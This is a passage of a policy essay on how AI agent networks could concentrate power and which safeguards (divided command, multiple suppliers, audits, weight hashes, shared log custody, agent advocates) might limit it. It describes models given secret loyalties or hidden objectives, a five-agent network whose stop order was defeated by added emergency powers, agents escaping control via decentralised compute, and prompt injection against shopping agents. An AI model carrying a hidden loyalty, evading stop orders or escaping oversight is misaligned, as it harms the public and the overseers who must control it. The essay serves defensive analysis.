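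A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because discussion had drawn them towards the facts that every agent already knew.

The clinic produced similar evidence. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the team often failed to act on information it had. Messaging could even make teams less successful. Across the clinic runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could. The teams without messaging could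 still read shared notes about each patient.

Making agents more willing to believe a lone colleague's warning would also make them more likely to believe a lone colleague's lie. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and scored its decisions, such as which route to take. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

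In the ministry, an agent that recognised the newspapers might therefore fail to persuade the others, even if the flow rules allowed it to speak. A reviewing agent that sees the whole task and can pause it looks more promising, since single agents with all the facts did so well. But none of these groups had to recognise an abuse of power or had an owner who wanted them to miss it.

### Stronger agents get better deals

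Power can also become concentrated through bargains that break no rules. In December 2025 Anthropic held Project Deal, a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents negotiated on Slack without human help. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

According to Baronchelli, people with the stronger agent sold the same items for more and paid less when they bought. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. In a survey afterwards, employees with the weaker agent gave their deals nearly the same fairness scores as everyone else, and did not realise that they had done worse.

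This is the most direct evidence here that better agents bring their owners an advantage, but it comes from colleagues trading household goods for a week. A concentration of power would require the advantage to build up over many deals. Suppose a landlord with 10,000 flats has an agent that gets 2% more rent than a weaker agent would. If the weaker agent would get €1,000 a month, each tenant pays €240 more a year and may never suspect it. The landlord collects an extra €2.4 million a year and could spend it on more flats and better agents.

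People without any agent may do worse still. Baronchelli cites a study in which language models chose between comparable products or academic papers based on their descriptions. The models tended to favour descriptions written by other language models, more than human judges did. If agents screen job applications or bids for contracts, people who write their own may be at a disadvantage.

Permissions and flow rules would not prevent any of this, because a skilful negotiator can stay within all of them. A complete log would show a polite exchange and a price that both sides accepted. To find the disadvantage, an auditor would have to rerun the negotiation with the agents swapped and compare the prices.

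## Can the constraints bind the people who own the network?

An administrator can close a dangerous gap in the ministry's permission table and open it again the next day if the minister asks, so the table does not limit the minister. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. The official who runs the payments network controls daily payments, but the minister controls the rules behind them, so a limit must restrict control over those rules to bind the minister.

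Forethought's coup report recommends several safeguards meant to bind the people who own the network. Some are laws and published principles, but many are design features, and most of those prevent anyone from giving an order, building a model or changing a safeguard alone.

### Splitting command of an army

Forethought recommends that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass down through several officials, as they do in a human army. Alternatively, an order could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with judges able to veto it.

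Suppose robot soldiers will enter the capital only on an order that carries digital signatures from several of five named officials. Each official has a 20% chance of signing an unlawful order. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time to sign a lawful one. If the five decide independently, the number of signatures required has these effects:

| Signatures required | Chance that an unlawful order goes through | Chance that a lawful emergency order goes through |
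|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Three signatures would be a reasonable compromise, but the protection depends on who the officials are. If the president appoints five loyalists who each have a 90% chance of signing, the unlawful order gets its three signatures 99% of the time. A president who can dismiss officials may not need to start with loyalists. If one candidate in five would sign, the president would have to try about fifteen people, on average, to find three who will, though a dozen dismissals would be hard to hide.

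When orders pass down a hierarchy, each officer commands only part of the force, so a plotter has to win over several of them. Each part would have to be small for this to prevent a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough. But a country at war needs a lawful way to bring the parts under one command, and a president could use this as a pretext for taking control of them all.

Both arrangements also depend on the software that checks the orders. Anyone who can update the robots can remove the check, so an update should need as many signatures as an order to deploy.

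### Buying from several suppliers

Signatures offer less protection if the company that built the robots has given them a secret loyalty, since the same company may have written the program that checks the signatures. Forethought therefore wants armies to use systems from several independent AI projects when developing their AI. It warns that buying from separate defence contractors may not provide that independence. If all the contractors rely on one AI company's models, a loyalty hidden in those models could reach every contractor's robots.

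An army could divide its robots among several suppliers. If three suppliers had equal shares, a secret loyalty at one company would affect only a third of the robots, though these might still take the capital unless the others fought back. Or the army could require two suppliers' systems to approve any use of force by a robot. One disloyal system could then not attack alone, but it could block a lawful defence by withholding approval.

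Forethought also suggests that different companies' AI systems could monitor one another, but expects this to work only while the companies have similar capabilities. This is one of its reasons for opposing a single national AI project. The people running such a project would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting loyalties in AI systems, so outsiders would have to trust the project's audits of itself.

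### Protecting models from the people who make them

Senior executives at an AI company may have, or demand, the access they need to change a model secretly. Forethought wants security that can stop even them, and proposes dividing the work of making a model among separate teams. One team would write the document that describes how the model should behave. A second would write the general code for turning such documents into training examples, a third would produce the examples for this particular model, and a fourth would train it.

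If the chief executive privately asked the people producing the examples to add some that favour the chief executive's companies, reviewers could compare the examples with the document and ask where the extra ones came from. Forethought would also have several people review all the code, though it concedes that two of them could conspire. It wants different human teams to control the stages even after AI can do all the work, so a company would have to keep paying people mainly so that they could refuse such requests.

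After training, the company can calculate a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. It works like the hashes that protect a log. The company saves it in several safe places, and if the army's copy of the model later produces a different hash, someone has changed that copy.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model is loyal, because someone may have inserted a secret loyalty before the company took the fingerprint. To look for a secret loyalty, auditors need to see how the company made the model. Forethought cites an experiment in which auditors who could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with access to the training data found it. Legitimate updates also change the weights, so each update needs a new fingerprint and another audit.

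In an agent network, the owner can change an agent's instructions or permissions without changing its weights. For the ministry, a fingerprint would therefore be much more useful if it also covered the instructions and the permission table, and if the audit office had a copy.

Forethought also recommends logging how an AI company's own staff use its models, along with each user's role and duties. A single session may look innocent, since repairing military software and attacking it both start with a search for weaknesses, and lobbying politicians is legal. Suspicious use is easier to spot across many sessions and alongside the user's job, for example if someone in marketing had held two hundred sessions about the army's command network.

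Reviewing logs afterwards helps only if a plotter needs many improper responses from the model. In an army, one improper response might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Forethought concludes that armies should not deploy AI systems until they are far more robust than those of 2025. Companies also have a reason to keep limited records, because courts can demand the logs as evidence against them.

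The most dangerous models inside a company are those without guardrails, because they will help with anything. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use one, or not training such models at all. Not training them is safer but inconvenient. Researchers often retrain models slightly in their ordinary work, and almost any such retraining could remove the guardrails, so a ban would also need controls on retraining. Forethought says these controls need more research.

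### If a leader can remove the limits

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially. One reason is that a leader who wants to abolish a safeguard may have to reveal why, because it is difficult to argue against one that has been in place for years and hardly slows anyone's work.

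This is a good argument for safeguards that impose little burden, and it also shows why officials should build them early. It is weaker in an emergency, when a leader can give a good reason for almost any exception. A leader also doesn't always need to remove a safeguard to get around it. In Sahoo and Shenk's five-agent network, adding emergency powers was enough to defeat a stop order, so anyone watching only for the repeal of a safeguard would have missed the change.

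Other people also need time to react. Suppose the ministry sends a hash of its permission table to the audit office every evening. If an administrator removes the approval rule at 9 a.m. and restores it at noon, the agents may send the money in between, and the evening hash will look normal. A better rule would have the bank accept a change only two weeks after the audit office receives it. The delay would give parliament or a court a chance to object, though any emergency exception would need guarding as carefully as the rule itself.

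Forethought also argues that the leader often can't remove a safeguard alone. For example, a government that rents AI can't change the terms of service by itself, and the AI company could build those terms into the system so that it refuses prohibited uses. Removing oversight would also take power away from legislators, company boards and others who could resist. Forethought particularly favours contracts that let either the government or the company veto dangerous uses.

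How well this works depends on what each side can do without the other. A government with several suppliers can drop the one that objects. It may also have its own copy of the model, or the power to pass a law that overrides the contract. Having more suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it can also make each supplier's refusal easier to get around. The ministry could avoid this by putting the same terms in every contract and giving parliament, as well as the supplier, the right to refuse changes.

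### What rival armies achieve

The claim that powerful actors will keep one another in check has a long history in military politics. Rulers have often used other security forces, such as presidential guards and militarised police, to check the regular army, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether counterbalancing works, using data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. A rival force has reason to fear that a new regime will demote or disband it. Obstacles to coordination between the forces mattered less. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book. The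 review also reports only weak links between an army's strength and a coup's success, so the results probably don't just reflect the size of the forces.

Many designs for agent networks rely on the less important of these mechanisms, restricting messages and using different models to make it hard for agents to conspire. But a robot from one supplier has no career to lose in a coup and no obvious reason to fight a robot from another. That reason would have to come from the people in charge. Three robot forces would probably check one another better if each were under a different institution that expected to lose its position after a coup. However, the comparison with human soldiers may understate the value of obstacles to coordination, because software can block messages between robots far more strictly than a general can stop officers from talking.

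De Bruin's findings are weaker evidence that rival forces can constrain a ruler. Counterbalancing helps rulers survive coups by soldiers, and the ruler usually decides which rival forces to create. A president who commands the army, the guard and the police has nothing to fear from their rivalry. It may even help the president stay in power illegally, since no single force can easily refuse orders on behalf of all of them.

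Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical about coup prevention in general. Between 1950 and 2013 coups became less frequent in the Middle East and North Africa, but rulers also stayed in office longer, and their risk of falling to a coup at some point during their rule stayed constant, even in autocracies that had taken precautions. Longer rule can offset a lower yearly risk. A ruler with a 2% chance of falling each year has about an 18% chance of falling within ten years, and if precautions halve the yearly risk but the ruler stays for twenty years, the total is still about 18%. Albrecht also found that coups succeeded more often when the central military leadership supported them, so safeguards among the lower ranks are of limited use if the top command is part of the plot.

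Counterbalancing has serious drawbacks. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that it can weaken an army's effectiveness and encourage repression of civilians. It also makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, because the rival force may fight. Even a failed attempt can help a ruler gather power. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin gives the example of Turkey, where President Erdoğan purged the army and public service, arrested opponents and closed media organisations after the failed coup of 2016.

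### Are would-be usurpers opportunists?

Forethought also argues that many people who might seize power would do so only if they found themselves able to. In its example, a leader considers a coup only after learning from a superintelligent model without guardrails that seizing power would best serve the leader's aims, and then gets a plan with plausible deniability from the model. Without access to that model, the leader might never have attempted a coup. A safeguard could therefore prevent such an attempt even if a determined plotter could have removed it.

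De Bruin's research casts doubt on the idea that plotters act only when they expect to win. If they did, making coups harder should reduce the number of attempts, but counterbalancing the military with a rival force did not reduce it. In some cases it provoked new attempts because soldiers resented the rival force. That resentment may have cancelled out a real deterrent effect, so the finding doesn't prove that plotters ignore their chances.

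Other evidence suggests that opportunity does matter. Albrecht found that plotters tended to strike just after a change of ruler or when a long-serving ruler had become a lame duck. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which covers 150 countries over four decades, identifies the armed forces' influence in government as by far the best predictor of coup risk. But it adds that the strongest predictors combine motive and opportunity. Influential soldiers have the means to seize power and may also have a position to defend.

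Limits of this kind should cause less resentment if they are part of the design from the beginning, and few people will notice what they can't do. A president who creates a rival guard takes status away from an army that already had it, but a new minister loses nothing if the AI system has never let one person acting alone search the opposition's bank records. Taking that permission away from a minister who has used it for three years would be much harder.

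Early limits may also be easier to agree on. Forethought argues that everyone, including powerful leaders, has an interest in preventing coups as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to carry one out. This is an argument for setting limits before one party or company has a clear lead, because a leader who already expects to win has much less reason to accept them.

### Which routes would the limits close?

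Only some routes to extreme power depend on networks that other people can limit. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people come to control humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It therefore leaves out cases in which AI systems take power.

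National leaders play a part in more than half of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it.

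These numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the exact figures. The post first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so its agreement with the coup report is not independent confirmation.

The table below covers the two largest routes in nonplus's report and some of the narrower ones in Forethought's. The verdicts are this author's inferences from how the limits work, not findings by nonplus or Forethought. They assume that the limits are technically sound and that, wherever possible, someone other than the would-be usurper controls them.

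| Route | Effect of limits on agent networks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Leave it untouched | The ruler has no need to adopt limits that bind the ruler |
| A democratic leader joins forces with an AI company | Slow it, and perhaps expose it | The partners control both the permissions and the models |
| A democratic leader gradually weakens the checks on office | Slow it and expose it | Courts, parliament and auditors can control some permissions |
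| A military commander turns robot soldiers on the government | Block it, if command is well divided | The commander can't give the order alone |
| A company sells an army or a ministry secretly loyal models | Block some attempts and expose others | Outside limits bind a disloyal agent too |
| A company hacks an army's robots | Slow it | Each stolen login gives access to only part of the force |
| A company builds its own weapons in secret | Leave it untouched, unless outsiders can see the work | The company owns the whole network |

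An alliance between a head of government and an AI company is dangerous because each was supposed to check the other. Together they can quickly change a contract that neither could change alone. The company no longer faces opposition from its own government, which has lost a supplier that might refuse its requests.

Limits can still help if removing them requires a third party's consent. Suppose the contract bars the company from removing the ban on partisan surveillance without parliament's signature, and the bank and other outside services refuse agents that lack the ban. The partners would then have to defeat parliament openly or, more likely, build a second network without the limits. Its agents would never pass through the ministry's gateway, so the ministry's logs would show no violations.

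Outsiders would need to look at the computers, not the ministry's agents, to find such a network. Forethought recommends that AI companies tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. An unexplained block of computing power serving the president's office could expose the plan. Several legislators from different parties would need this information, since the partners could otherwise control who learned of it.

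**Gradual erosion.** An elected leader could gain lasting power without a sudden coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how political leaders could use AI to entrench themselves, for example by using better surveillance and law enforcement against the opposition. This depends on thousands of decisions across ordinary ministries, so limits on agent networks have more chances to constrain the leader than they would during a single night of fighting. If the tax agency's agents can open an audit only for reasons that a court has approved, and the electoral commission owns its own agents, the leader has to overcome these bodies one at a time, and each attempt leaves a record. But records help only while voters, judges or legislators can still act on them, and a patient leader may wait for a friendly majority that will change the rules lawfully.

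The 8% estimate for a company acting alone is lower than public discussion of powerful AI companies might suggest, but it is still about a third of the total. It also assumes that the government can see what the company is doing. If the government's analysts, auditors and police all rely on that company's agents, the company could influence what they notice. Independent suppliers, outside gateways and monitors that the company doesn't run would protect the government's view of the company, and so support the assumption behind the estimate.

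The constraints would do much less inside the company. A chief executive who owns every agent, computer and log in a secret weapons project can set the permissions at will. Separating duties among staff would help only if they could refuse to take part and report the project, and if outsiders could check that the teams still existed. If the constraints halved the risk from company-led routes and changed nothing else, nonplus's total would fall from about 23% to about 19%.

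A design for a ministry in a democracy cannot bind an autocrat who never adopts it. Forethought says that its analysis of safeguards is specific to democratic countries, although many of the principles apply more widely. Democracies could use permissions and flow rules to protect their own networks from data theft and sabotage by an autocracy's models, but this would not stop the autocracy from building better AI.

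According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but it also helps activists to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that a system that predicts who will oppose the regime needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents.

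The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. Suppose 4,000 of a country's 40 million adults are planning to resist. A system with a low threshold catches 90% of them, or 3,600 people, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 400,000. Fewer than 1% of the people it flags are real opponents. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to about 4,000 but catch only 40% of the opponents, missing 2,400.

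Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this dilemma to persist however good the engineering gets, partly because citizens change their behaviour when they know the state is watching. Even so, much better predictions would make the choice less painful. An autocrat also may not need to identify every opponent if loyal AI agents run the ministries and robots guard the palace.

An autocrat might also adopt many of these limits voluntarily to guard against subordinates, as rulers do when they counterbalance their armies. The autocrat would divide command among generals, give each agent few permissions and have every log sent to the ruler's own office, but keep the right to change the rules. Such a network could meet a high technical standard and pass a test for dangerous coalitions, and it would make the ruler harder to remove.

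## Who controls the constraints, and could they concentrate power themselves?

An autocrat who collects every agent's logs turns a safeguard into a means of control. The same could happen more gradually in a democracy. Suppose one company issues the identifiers for all of a country's agents, stores their logs and runs the gateways that check their actions. Even if it owned none of the agents, it could cancel a charity's identifier and so shut the charity's agents out of every bank. It could also learn from the logs which firms were in trouble, and slow down a competitor's payments at the gateway.

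### What the monitors learn

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, assesses identifiers, monitoring and logs, and acknowledges that a government or deployer could use such measures to spy on people's private lives. As agents take over people's everyday tasks, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Agents can also be easier to monitor than people, since so much of what they do passes through a deployer.

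Monitoring agents that have no deployer can also concentrate power. A few cloud companies dominate the market, so if they monitored their customers, they would be monitoring much of society. A thief who broke into one could steal the data it had gathered. If banks and shops admitted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if the deployers kept excessive logs or didn't support the user's language.

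Chan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for the riskiest services, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens. Rules could cover large businesses before individuals. The law could also reduce the liability of users who follow the standards. The researchers accept that voluntary standards may miss malicious users.

The online essay *Severe control over AI agents as a tool for mass-surveillance* raises a stronger objection to a related proposal, in which a trusted body would issue identifiers only to agents it judged safe. The writer argues that to judge safety, the body would need to know each agent's model, its current task and everything it knows about its user, including illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The writer doubts that governments would leave such valuable information to anyone else, and says that 93%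 of people live outside liberal democracies. The essay proposes requiring full identifiers only for business and government agents. Personal agents would show a user ID and perhaps the version of their model, and only a court could order them to reveal more.

The objection is strongest against a body that inspects what agents know. A registry of pseudonyms reveals much less, but still too much if an agent shows the same pseudonym to a pharmacy, a clinic and a railway. Anyone who combined their records could probably identify the user. Using a different pseudonym for each service would make that harder.

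Exempting personal agents also creates a loophole for officials. A minister's adviser could use a personal agent to direct the ministry's network and claim that the agent's records were private. To prevent this, the ministry's gateway would have to block instructions from personal agents.

### Whom does a personal agent serve?

The companies best placed to run these services already control much of what people do online. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of personal agent. A **platform agent** is controlled by a platform company and acts in that company's interests, even while it carries out tasks for a user. An **agent advocate** acts only for its user, as a lawyer should act only for a client.

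They expect platform agents to win by default, because platform companies already have the users, data and money. An agent that had handled someone's shopping and messages for years would have intimate information about that person. It could steer what they bought and read, and they would find it hard to leave, since a new agent would have none of that information.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026, according to *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026). The piece introduces a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Colville warns that a few of these companies could become the gateway to most of the economy. They could charge shops excessive commissions, favour advertisers, and use personal data to work out the most each customer would pay. They could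 also put political pressure on people by controlling their access to essential services.

Whether the market is heading that way is debatable. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and reports falling prices. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes the rivalry among AI assistants as intense. But the economic consultancy Fideres, in *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together rose from about 85% of usage in 2025 to 91% in 2026. These findings are compatible, since dozens of companies can make models while three assistants account for most usage. Three strong rivals may also compete hard for new users while treating existing users badly if those users can't easily leave.

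### Why platforms keep outside agents out

A user-controlled agent is of little use if shops and banks refuse to deal with it. Amazon tried to keep out the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

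According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon justified keeping the assistant out by claiming that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy vulnerabilities. Amazon also said it had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers. The privacy concern is reasonable, because an attacker might use a prompt injection to make a shopping agent reveal a customer's address or order something the customer didn't want. The advertising concern is mainly about protecting Amazon's income.

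In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court had to decide who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under an anti-hacking law. The browser runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool. It ruled only on that question and left open whether Amazon could sue on other grounds, such as tort.

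The ruling weakens one of the platforms' legal tools. It doesn't make the assistant an agent advocate, because Perplexity still receives the pictures and decides what the assistant does next. A company could comply fully with the court's reasoning and still steer its users towards shops that paid it.

Outside agents also cost platforms money. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to platforms, an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user to answer a single request. It also cites an estimate that programs collecting training data for AI companies produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents working for users. A platform that can't tell the two apart has a practical reason to block both.

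### A right to use one's own agent

Pattison and colleagues propose a compromise with three parts. Anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Agents should identify themselves and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Finally, platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and should use the least restrictive means that works.

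Under these rules, Amazon could limit how many pages an agent opened each minute, or block a type of agent that tests had shown was easy to trick, but it could not block every outside agent to protect its own assistant. Where people can visit a website anonymously, an agent would prove that someone had authorised it without saying who.

Platforms object that they own their computers and needn't help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues reply that platforms already have to tolerate screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a website. The comparison is weaker for agents that take actions such as spending money, which a screen reader can't do. The researchers would still allow restrictions that prevent fraud or cover real costs, and would let websites meant for people, such as support groups, keep agents out.

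Disclosure on both sides still leaves the platform with an advantage. An identifier that lets Amazon admit honest agents also lets it find and slow down its competitors' agents, which is presumably why Perplexity refused to use one. So the right to send an agent has to come with the duty to identify it, and someone other than the platform has to judge whether a restriction is justified. The Open Markets Institute suggests that a neutral body set minimum security standards for agents, so that platforms can't use safety as a pretext.

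In July 2026, US senator Mark Warner introduced a bill along these lines, the AI AGENT Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would create a framework for consumers' agents. An earlier draft would have required platforms with more than 50 million US users a month to let people delegate tasks to outside agents, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The draft covered social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services. A citizen who wanted an agent to challenge a ministry's decision would need a similar right against the government.

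### Open protocols and the services behind them

Kapoor and colleagues also want open protocols, which are public rules for how agents exchange messages. If any agent can talk to any other, a shop and a customer don't need to join the same platform, just as people can email each other through different companies.

A protocol lets two agents deal with each other but doesn't stop either from cheating. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose routing agents' transactions through clearinghouses, which would look for fraud and collusion and help people who had lost money. They don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would do a single job, whereas a platform bundles many.

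Limiting a clearinghouse to a single job may not be enough to stop its operator from gaining power. If every agent had to use the same clearinghouse, its operator could see all their deals, raise its fees or refuse a customer. Several clearinghouses would give people a choice, but each might then miss collusion that took place partly through another. They could find it by sharing their records, but that would recreate the central store of information that the design was meant to avoid.

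User-controlled agents also need a model to run on. Kapoor and colleagues consider models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic too fragile to rely on, since a company can change its strategy. They want governments to fund open models and computing power. The policy report *AI Neutrality* (2026) recommends instead that companies selling access to their models treat all business customers neutrally. That duty would help a small company whose agent competed with its model supplier's, but only if a regulator could detect subtle discrimination, such as slightly slower answers.

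Even a well-supplied agent may not be loyal to its user. Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make an agent serve its user reliably, that a company offering agent advocates might later turn them into platform agents, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed.

### Changing supplier without losing the rules

Customers have some power over a supplier if they can leave. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that people should be able to take their history with an AI system to a competitor, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. This would remove much of the lock-in that Kapoor and colleagues fear. It would also create a single file describing years of someone's life, which a thief or a jealous partner could copy.

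An organisation that replaces its agent has to move more than its history. In the ministry, a replacement agent might be able to use the same tools but treat an approval differently. For example, DeepSeek's agent software can treat an approval as covering one use of a tool, while OpenAI's Codex can apply it to a whole category of commands for a session. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes keeping the rules and records in a "host" that the organisation controls. The supplier's agent can only propose actions. The host allows or blocks each action, carries out those it allows and records the result.

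Majid illustrates the design with a purchase:

1. An agent prepares an order, and a manager approves it.
2. The agent changes the delivery address. The host treats this as a new action, so the old approval no longer counts and the manager has to approve it again.
3. The host uses up a permission that works only once and sends the order. The connection fails before a reply arrives.
4. The organisation switches to another supplier's agent. The host shows the new agent that the order may already exist, and blocks any conflicting order until there is evidence of what happened.

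Without the host, the new agent might order everything twice or assume that the first approval still applied. The protection depends on every important action passing through the host. Majid has not yet built or tested the system.

The design moves power from the AI supplier to whoever runs the host. This is an improvement for a company that fears dependence on one supplier. But a small business that couldn't run its own host would have to rent one, and could become as dependent on the host's operator as it had been on the supplier.

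In the ministry, easy switching would help the minister drop a supplier that refused an improper request. But the host would also apply the ministry's rules to the new supplier, so the minister could not avoid the ban on paying relatives by choosing a more obliging company. The rules would hold only if the audit office, or another outside body, controlled the part of the host that applies them.

### Devices that people own

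People could reduce their dependence on a platform by running agents at home. According to Stanger, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip in May 2026 that would let a laptop run a model with 120 billion parameters. Private documents could then stay on the laptop. Stanger points out, however, that the owner gains little power if the vendor writes the agent's permissions and can revise them, because the vendor's rules would still take priority over the owner's instructions.

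Letting owners refuse every update would solve that problem, but an agent that never received security repairs would become easy to attack. It might be safer to let the vendor install urgent repairs at once but require the owner's consent for changes to what the agent may do or whose interests it serves. Someone would have to check that the vendor described each update honestly. If the vendor also had to publish a hash of every update, it could not secretly send a special version to one journalist, because that version's hash would be missing from the public list.

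The agent also depends on the device's operating system. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals access to the same features their own services use. Bruegel (2026) calls the European Commission's draft measures for Google's Android the first important test of whether regulators will use the law to keep AI services competitive. Without such access, an independent agent installed on a phone might be unable to read the calendar or answer a call, while Google's agent could do both.

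### Logs with several keepers

To keep logs from giving one party too much power, Chan and colleagues suggest sharing custody of them or placing them in data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. The risks depend on how custody is shared. If three bodies each hold a complete copy, the ministry can't easily destroy the evidence, but any one of the three can spy on the people recorded in the logs.

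Encryption offers a better balance. Each body keeps a copy of the encrypted log, and a mathematical technique called secret sharing splits the key so that, for example, any two of the three can open the log together. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of trying to misuse the log and a separate 10% chance of losing or withholding what it holds. If the three act independently:

| Who keeps the log | Chance that someone misuses it | Chance that nobody can consult it |
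|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Three bodies, each with a readable copy | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three bodies, any two of which can open it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three bodies, which must all agree to open it | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three bodies makes both dangers less likely than relying on a single keeper, provided the minister doesn't appoint all three. The platform company is still a problem, because it sees what its agents do before anyone encrypts the log. Stanger gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an example of a partial solution. It lets a company prove what software its computers are running while preventing it from reading what people do on them.

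### Does decentralising a system spread power?

Many of these remedies divide a service among more parties. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and human flourishing, argues that this does not necessarily divide power. It mainly criticises the idea that communities should own small AI models and govern them together. Supporters of this idea rarely say who belongs to the community, and the people who attend its meetings are usually activists and professionals, so a well-organised minority can take over.

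A network of independent communities also needs someone to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes. The communities mostly lack the money, skill and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement, and whoever does it gains power over the rest. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) show how this can happen, since anyone may join them but a few voters often decide the result.

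Decentralisation can also help agents escape control. If an agent can pay for its own computing and move between machines with different owners, a court may find nobody able to stop it. No company or government would then hold power over the agent, but that would not help the people it harmed.

The Cosmos Institute favours many overlapping institutions, each with limited authority, rather than decentralisation for its own sake. A medical licensing body could refuse to approve clinics that use unsafe AI, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's buyers could choose another product. An AI company would have to satisfy all of them and could not succeed by capturing a single regulator. A reader's comment on the institute's essay objects that professionals may declare a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. The institute also concedes that no number of such bodies can break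 up the small group of companies that build the most powerful models.

Baronchelli reaches a similar conclusion about markets in which agents bargain. Although each owner authorises their own agent's deals, nobody authorises the prices and customs that emerge from thousands of them. Baronchelli thinks the single sovereign that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder is less likely than a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer different institutions to hold different powers. The test is whether a person harmed by the combined result of many agents' actions can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

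For the ministry and its suppliers, the powers might be divided like this:

| Power | Who might hold it | Who could check the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and cancel identifiers | Several certification companies | A court that hears appeals |
| Keep the logs | The audit office, a court and a data trust, any two of which can open them | A privacy regulator |
| Run the gateways | The bank and each agency, for their own services | A competition regulator |
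| Investigate abuses | The audit office | A court that approves requests for named records |
| Write the technical standards | A standards body with open membership | Parliament |

A supplier could choose the most lenient of the certification companies. A single public certifier would prevent this but could exclude anyone it disliked. Complaints could also go unresolved even if every body involved is honest. If Alba's agent lost a contract because a certifier, a gateway and a log keeper had each made a small mistake, each might send Alba to the others. One of them would need a duty to accept the complaint and the power to get answers from the rest.

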